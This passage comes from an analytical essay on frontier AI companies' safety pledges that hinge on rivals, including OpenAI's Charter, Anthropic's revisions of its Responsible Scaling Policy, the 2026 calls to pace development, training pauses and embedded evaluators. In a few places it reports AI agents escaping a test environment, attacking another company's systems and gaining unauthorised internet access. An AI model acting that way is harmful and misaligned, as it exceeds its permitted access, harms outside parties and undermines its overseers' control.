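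| Mistral | Not a signatory | None published | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI has two grades because the institute gave it a C in the table and a C+ in the text. Anthropic is first or joint first in every column. Microsoft ties for first on the White House commitments but has only a median score for its framework, so a company that keeps its easier promises may still have a weak written policy on the harder ones.

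The most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This finding is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. In the detailed findings, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the summary attributes this view to the reviewers in general and applies it to all four companies.

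The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Two of the index's 37 indicators reward agreement with the institute. One is whether a company endorsed the institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and the other is whether it answered the questionnaire. A company could reasonably decline to do either and still be careful with its models.

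Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing a model's safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

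The Future of Life Institute hopes that public grades will counterbalance competitive pressure by giving companies a reputation to protect. It is trying to make broken promises easier to detect and more damaging to the companies that break them. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the questionnaire was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he took the number of replies as a sign that they care. But xAI did not reply this time, though it always had before, and the four leading developers weakened their pledges despite the grading.

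### How to test the effect of mentioning a race

None of these studies can show whether mentioning competitors makes a code or commitment more likely to be kept. McNamara and colleagues varied whether people saw a code, but not whether the code discussed rivals. All the Seoul signatories agreed to the same text, so we can't compare companies that promised to ignore their rivals with companies that didn't. Safety frameworks do differ in whether they mention competitors, but the companies behind them differ too. A developer near the front has more reason to write about competitors and also feels more pressure from them. If it then cuts its tests short, the clause about competitors may have encouraged it to, or competitive pressure may have led it both to write the clause and to shorten the tests.

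An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly give developers one of two company policies, identical except that only one includes the sentence "We will not shorten safety tests because a competitor has released a model." They would tell half the developers with each policy that a rival had just launched a model, then ask every developer to decide whether to cut a planned test short. The invented figures below show how many would cut it short.

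| Policy | No rival launch | Rival launch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| With the sentence | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

In this example, the sentence halves the effect of the rival's launch. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, the researchers would need about 280 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,100 in total. McNamara and colleagues had 168. Adding a third policy, which allowed shorter tests if competitors had shortened theirs, could show whether such an exception makes people less careful than a policy that doesn't mention competitors.

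Such an experiment would still measure what people say they would do. To measure what companies actually do, researchers would need to know how long each company tested its models before and after it adopted a clause about competitors. Suppose a company usually tests for eight weeks, but for only five when a rival has just released a model. If those five weeks become seven after it adopts the clause, while a similar company without one stays at five, the clause has probably helped. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each chooses when to change its policy, so even good records would leave room for other explanations.

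## Promises that depend on what competitors do

Nobody has run such an experiment on AI developers, so the best available evidence is the history of the few written promises that mention rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the most specific ones.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI left the details to later agreements, but said the promise would typically be triggered by a condition such as the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

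The promise is a reasonable response to the concern in the Charter about a race late in AGI development, because a leader that expects the runner-up to help has time to finish its safety tests. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe AGI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with that attitude give up less safety because losing matters less to them.

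But the Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. So OpenAI promised both to try to lead and to give way if it fell behind. A company that has spent years trying to lead will find it hard to admit that a rival is about to win.

The promise was also easier to make in 2018, when OpenAI was a young nonprofit that declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A nonprofit can hand its work to another project without wiping out anyone's investment. By April 2026, Anthropic was valued at $800 billion, on a par with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026).

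### Has a safer project come close first?

Anthropic is the obvious candidate. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by early 2027 at the latest, which fell within the two years of OpenAI's example. It has matched or beaten OpenAI in each of the published comparisons of safety practices described earlier. Mowshowitz considered it arguably in the lead by the spring of 2026. Someone who accepts all three points could fairly conclude that OpenAI should have offered to help.

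OpenAI would have several replies. Anthropic forecast what AI would be able to do, but didn't give odds that it would build such a system itself. A system that reasons like a Nobel laureate might still not outperform people at most paid work, much of which isn't research. The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned", and it gives its trigger only as an example of what the condition "might be".

The best reply is that the promise applies only if the other project comes close "before we do". If OpenAI thinks it is about as near to AGI as Anthropic, neither has come close first, so the promise doesn't apply. This is a fair reading of the text, but it also shows the promise's main weakness. Neither developer has to step aside when the two are about even, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners.

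OpenAI also decides whether the condition has been met, although it would lose the most by deciding that it has. The promise would have been much easier to test if it had included an outside judge or a duty to publish a yearly estimate of how close each project was.

OpenAI didn't act as though the promise applied. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its models. Desmarais reports that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, and that some users switched from ChatGPT to Claude in protest. Taking a rival's place with a customer is ordinary competition, though it doesn't breach the Charter if the trigger hasn't been met.

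### The principles of April 2026

OpenAI's new statement, "Our principles", published in April 2026, doesn't include the promise to step aside. The closest thing to an explanation that Desmarais quotes is OpenAI's remark that it has become "a much larger force in the world". The omission doesn't formally cancel the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it now.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* lists the new headings as democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In 2018 OpenAI's main worry was that a race would leave too little time for safety, whereas in 2026 it was that a few companies might control superintelligence. Altman had written on his blog earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology so that nobody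 held the ring. This is still a concern about competition, but the remedy is wide access to AI, which OpenAI sells. The Decoder points out that Altman doesn't propose a market of many competing providers as an alternative to concentrated power.

OpenAI still connects rivals with caution in one passage, where it expects that it may need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further". This is much weaker than the Charter's promise because it has no trigger and commits OpenAI to nothing definite. Its one advantage is that it doesn't depend on who is ahead, so it could apply in a close race.

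In the adaptability principle, OpenAI reserves the right to change course and pledges to be open about when and how its principles change. This is more candid than the Charter, which contained no hint that the promise might lapse. But OpenAI could also drop any new promise about rivals whenever it wanted.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its exceptions

Anthropic took a different approach in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the earliest of the safety frameworks. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, requires Anthropic to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and protect its model weights from theft. Anthropic committed to pausing "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures",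 regardless of what its competitors did.

There was always an exception, however, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, traces how it grew. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, also let Anthropic lower its safeguards in a more ordinary situation, where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own part in it, and press the US government for regulation.

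Anthropic's reason was that its own model would add little risk once a rival's was out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1%. A rival releases an unguarded model, which raises the chance to 3%, and a similar model from Anthropic would raise it to 3.2%. Anthropic's model looks like a small addition because it adds only 0.2 percentage points, while the rival's added 2. But if Anthropic had released first, its model would have added the 2 points. Whichever developer goes second looks nearly harmless, so one that wants to relax its safeguards only has to wait for another to do it first.

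Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, even though the policy presented them as unilateral.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the change was "driven by a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic used this standard argument about racing to explain why it would no longer promise to stop alone. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

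The new policy lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. The first column includes keeping at least the ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights now appears only in the second, whose recommendations Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic (2026) lists the old policy's achievements in the post announcing the new version. The old policy had forced the company to build better filters for dangerous requests, and the full set of ASL-3 safeguards had been in use since May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU had since written the idea into law.

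Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to make clear when a model became dangerous, but the tests gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards planned for later levels looked unachievable for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the report's highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

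Competition is only part of this argument. Ambiguous tests and an impossible security standard would be problems even for a company with no rivals. But competition was the decisive part. The old policy required a company that couldn't meet a standard to pause, and Anthropic found a pause unacceptable because it expected others to carry on.

The timing suggests that the old thresholds were about to apply. In its dated list of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Had the model reached that threshold, the policy would have required a formal case that it was safe. The rewrite two weeks later removed the threshold. Anthropic still published a report on the model's risks, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work.

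### The three scenarios of Appendix A

The new promises about rivals are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Trigger | What Anthropic promises | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
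| Anthropic in the lead | It has built, or will imminently build, a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can | Anthropic judges the competitors' position by its own best efforts |
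| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it | No promise to delay |

The appendix leaves out the most familiar kind of race. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all close to a highly capable model, and only one of the competitors is careful. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither of the promises to delay applies. Anthropic might still have to copy a good safeguard from the careful competitor, but it could do that without slowing down.

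The second scenario is also hard to trigger, because one careless company is enough to prevent it. If four competitors are near the threshold, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor. If every developer adopted the same clause, they could all race without breaking it.

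The first scenario is easier to trigger, since it doesn't depend on how careful anyone else is, but its value depends on the size of the lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous essay on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably won't have even a month of lead time to use. A lead that short might not count, because a competitor a month behind will "soon" have a highly capable model, and the policy doesn't define "soon". A delay also uses up the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic were ten weeks ahead and considered a lead under four weeks insignificant, the policy could require a delay of at most six weeks, even if Anthropic hadn't contained the risk by then.

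Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Since version 3.1, from April 2026, the policy has also stated that nothing in the appendix prevents a pause in other circumstances. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" one. This clarification is useful, but a company can pause without a policy that allows it.

Another clause in the policy sets conditions on using competitors to justify going ahead. It applies if Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. Anthropic must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' in its next risk report. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve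 the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. These requirements don't prevent a release, but they make the justification public.

### How GovAI's authors and Mowshowitz judged the change

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They say the main change is the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could produce the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing. In practice it will often be unsure and will then stay at its starting point, which was more cautious under the old policy.

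They defend the change by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, as it did. They think the third was best, since a promise that nobody intends to keep is worse than an honest statement of limits. They also welcome the promise to copy competitors' better safeguards, and they note that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing protection.

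This argument is persuasive against keeping a promise of an unlimited pause, but less so against making any unconditional pause commitment. Anthropic could have promised to stop for a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, whenever a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. That would have limited what it could lose to a rival, and outsiders could have checked whether it complied. Williams and Freund themselves think Anthropic could have made more unilateral promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys its most capable models.

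They also worry that governments will get a weaker warning. A company that paused because its own tests frightened it would be very believable, and a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release won't have the same effect. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so others might use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding any transparency in exchange.

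Mowshowitz's criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher and mostly concerns trust. He agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that it was better to admit this before a crisis than during one. But he says people had relied on the promise, and some had considered it when deciding whether to work at Anthropic or support it. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, telling a critic that the conditions for pausing "are very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast.

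Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed revisions and had contained an exception since 2023. Mowshowitz answers that the old exception read like an emergency measure. Under version 2, it applied only if a rival had already reached a threshold or was about to. Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, even if the added risk isn't small. He expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become an excuse for nearly any release.

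Mowshowitz is right about how the text changed, though the first scenario of Appendix A still restrains a company that is far enough ahead. His complaint about trust applies even with that exception. A promise that holds whatever rivals do is valuable mainly because others can plan around it, and the rewrite made every later promise of this kind less believable, including those from other companies. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like", and that the new commitments still have some force because outsiders can check more of them. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

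### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The appendix may already have had its first test. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the amendment with the company's earlier filings. Eight days before the amendment, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

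There are two ways to meet it. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve that, because twice the effort doesn't always produce twice the progress.

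Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, and it relied on expectation, basing its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had said that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

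Appendix A applies to models, and under the policy a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. But the second way of meeting the threshold depends on the pace of progress across several models, so it's unclear which model, if any, has crossed it. The first scenario also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If the models it expects are close, half of that trigger has probably been met. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify these models or specify when they will arrive.

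The other half is harder, since Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same point. Without that evidence, it isn't "in the lead" in the policy's sense. The second scenario then requires strong evidence that every close competitor can show it has contained catastrophic risk. That looks unlikely, since the best grade any company received in the 2026 AI Safety Index was a C+. Most likely, the threshold has made Appendix A relevant without obliging Anthropic to delay anything.

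Secrecy makes this hard to settle. Even METR, which read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, found it a close call whether the company had passed the threshold by mid-July. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's unpublished figures, just short of 2. Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence from public documents because it could help competitors move faster. If competitors also redact their evidence, no company can easily get the clear evidence about the others that the appendix requires. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, a promise that depends on rivals can work only as well as the companies can observe one another.

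Anthropic has so far said publicly that it is "evaluating the implications" and will publish more. The threshold does call for several measures that don't depend on competitors. For example, the company should record all critical AI development inside it and have AI search the records for threats. It should also become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed a goal of this kind for biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying "we undertook it proactively", which suggests that the appendix didn't require the delay.

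Williams and Freund explain that the threshold in version 3.0 was Anthropic's earlier definition of its highest level of research automation. Under the old policy, a model at that level would have needed much stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. Anthropic has since redefined the threshold, and has met it only on the basis of what it expects, so we can't be sure that the old promise would have applied by now. But less than nine months after removing the promise, Anthropic announced that it had reached roughly the point the promise was written for.

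Amodei (2026) still makes one promise that doesn't mention competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The essay also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. The promise to stop is unilateral, but its condition is very hard to meet. Anthropic's leaders would have to stop believing that safe AI is possible, and they have strong reasons to go on believing it.

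### Clauses in other companies' frameworks

Other frontier developers have written exceptions much like Anthropic's second version. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

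That last condition improves on Anthropic's old exception, which set no minimum, but it still allows standards to fall a long way. Suppose two careful companies each have safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and a careless one releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 4. Each careful company could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the careless one, so the least careful developer would determine how far the other two could lower their standards.

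Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommends some measures for the whole industry and warns that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic took the same approach when it rewrote its framework a year later. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, addresses competitors less directly. Its most serious risk category covers models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so a Meta model arguably falls outside that category if a competitor's model already enables the same outcome.

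Companies revise these texts often. The AI Safety Index found in July 2026 that all four developers had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Williams and Freund had feared that Anthropic's change would spread, but OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses are older than Anthropic's version 3.0, so Anthropic can't have been the only source of the idea.

### Restraint or release

In these cases, mentioning rivals has done more to release companies from restraint than to impose it. None includes a public decision to slow down because of a clause about rivals. OpenAI never announced that its condition had been met, and then left the promise out of its new principles. Anthropic hasn't said that Appendix A requires a delay. But competition has been the stated reason for loosening a promise, most clearly in Anthropic's rewrite.

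The best-documented success came from a promise that was supposed to hold whatever rivals did. Anthropic says its old policy forced it to build the ASL-3 safeguards. But the burden was manageable, and the company never had to choose between keeping its promise and keeping its position in the race. We don't know whether Anthropic would have kept the promise if doing so had been harder, and its decision to withdraw the promise suggests that it wouldn't have.

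We also don't know what the companies would have done if they had never written about rivals. Anthropic can loosen a promise without mentioning them. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed their security standard so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that few employees could do this and that the theft wouldn't add much to the risk. Without an exception for competitors, Anthropic might never have promised to pause, or might have abandoned that promise sooner. OpenAI's Charter may also have affected decisions that outsiders never saw.

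The few companies here compete with one another and copy one another's frameworks, so they aren't independent cases. The differences in how their clauses are worded are more informative. Some clauses require a company to do more when its rivals are careful, and others allow it to do less when its rivals are careless. A company can invoke the second kind on evidence of a single careless competitor. The first kind usually requires evidence about all of them, so it will apply less often even if the company interprets both honestly.

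Anthropic will have to be more specific in its next risk report, which is due by February 2027. Its policy requires a report every three to six months, and the last one came out in August 2026. In the next one, Anthropic must state whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its answer relies on what competitors are doing, it must include the comparison.

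## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and what companies then did

In the second half of 2026, senior people at the leading AI companies began to describe the race between their companies as a danger, often more bluntly than any company principle had. The companies also interrupted training three times. To judge whether the statements had any effect, we have to ask which actions the companies would have taken anyway after a security failure or a government order.

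### The July statement

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 28 July, employees of several competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures. They warn that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say the world may need more time, but "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

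This statement treats the race as a hazard, and its signatories address it to the US government. None of the four companies' letters to the White House in March 2025 had relied on this argument. Now the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and Anthropic's chief executive were making it to the same government. They were not defying their employers. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

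The signatories make one request in the statement, that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

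Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in an essay on 6 September, calling the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd. He believed that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Three days before the essay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards artificial general intelligence. Two days after the essay, it announced that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. These announcements are consistent with Pachocki's position, which left room for going fast a little longer, but they make his warning hard to distinguish from carrying on as before. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on the day of the mathematics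 announcement, wrote of the two companies that "neither company is acting responsibly".

### Amodei's three steps and the executives who agreed

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development markedly that summer, and the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment had shown what a badly aligned group of them might do. He thought that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. He proposed three steps:

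- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whatever its competitors did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

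Anthropic therefore committed unilaterally to letting people observe it. Any limit on speed came in the second and third steps, which require other companies and governments to agree. The essay says that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

Amodei also limited how far the slowdown should go. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as writing that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. If U.S. companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. The essay therefore treats the race as both a hazard and a condition, because how far American companies should slow depends on how close the Chinese ones are.

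Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", though he had deliberately stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details still needed to be worked out.

As in the stag hunt described earlier, such posts can help if the other companies believe them, but they take very little effort to write. Altman's support was the most specific. He promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also made clear that pacing didn't mean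 stopping.

Altman had told Fortune the day before that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale has a real cost, but he gave the interview before Amodei's essay came out, so the essay can't have caused the decision.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training for two weeks from late July after finding that agents it was testing had escaped and attacked another company's systems. The pause covered only some of its training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI announced a second pause because an agent had gained unauthorised internet access five days earlier. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company also stopped running its most capable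 models. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the security gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others.

OpenAI blamed a security failure for each pause, and there is no reason to doubt that explanation, though the dates alone could suggest that the calls for restraint were responsible. The first pause began at about the time of the July statement, and the second came 13 days after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay. Pausing to fix a security failure does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had changed its mind about competing with other companies.

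The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop while its rivals carry on. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It isn't clear how much the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, or whether the company would have paused without the publicity. OpenAI may also have had little choice, since continuing might have led to another attack on outsiders.

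It is also unclear whether the first pause was related to OpenAI's safety framework, which requires a halt at the top tier of risk. Several outside experts thought the July incident might have reached that tier, but Nolan reported that OpenAI hadn't confirmed it. Confirmation would make the pause a rare case of a developer keeping a written promise to stop, but without it, the pause looks more like an emergency repair. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

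### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is better evidence that a statement changed a company's behavior. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress by January wasn't good enough. He said it was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

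Amodei said no incident forced the delay. He wrote that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

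By his figures, Anthropic's six-week delay is roughly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. If all the American developers delayed by six weeks and the Chinese ones didn't slow down at all, the Americans could do this four to eight times before losing their lead. Anthropic's delay is therefore a sizeable concession to OpenAI and Google, but well within the limit Amodei set for China.

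There are still reasons for caution. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how firm the November date was, and the month was over by the time Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect a model from theft, and this may be the same delay. The company had also just met its own threshold for automated AI research, which calls for stronger safeguards, though Appendix A probably didn't require it to wait.

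The share sale probably doesn't explain the delay either. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later. It might have preferred to tell buyers after the sale, but that would explain only the timing of the announcement. Shareholders didn't seem to mind the news, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but the rise would encourage a company that expects investors to punish caution.

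The delay also affects only a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, and its existing products stayed on sale. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He presented this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

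It is fair to call the wait a small step. Suppose progress that used to take a year now takes 26 weeks and involves one new frontier model. The two-week wait would extend that to 28 weeks at most, and probably less, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The two weeks might be more useful for finding faults in a new model before it starts to influence its successors than for slowing progress.

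Unlike most of what Anthropic had promised since February, the wait doesn't depend on competitors. It is also easy to check, at least for somebody inside the company.

### Evaluators and shared standards

Anthropic began to keep its promise about evaluators within a week. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will test models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) ties the partnership directly to Amodei's essay and says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

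METR, a nonprofit, is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information. That is reasonable for trade secrets, but it limits what competitors can learn about Anthropic's pace, and a conditional slowdown would depend on that information.

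OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. OpenAI didn't mention that promise. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise, though he hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

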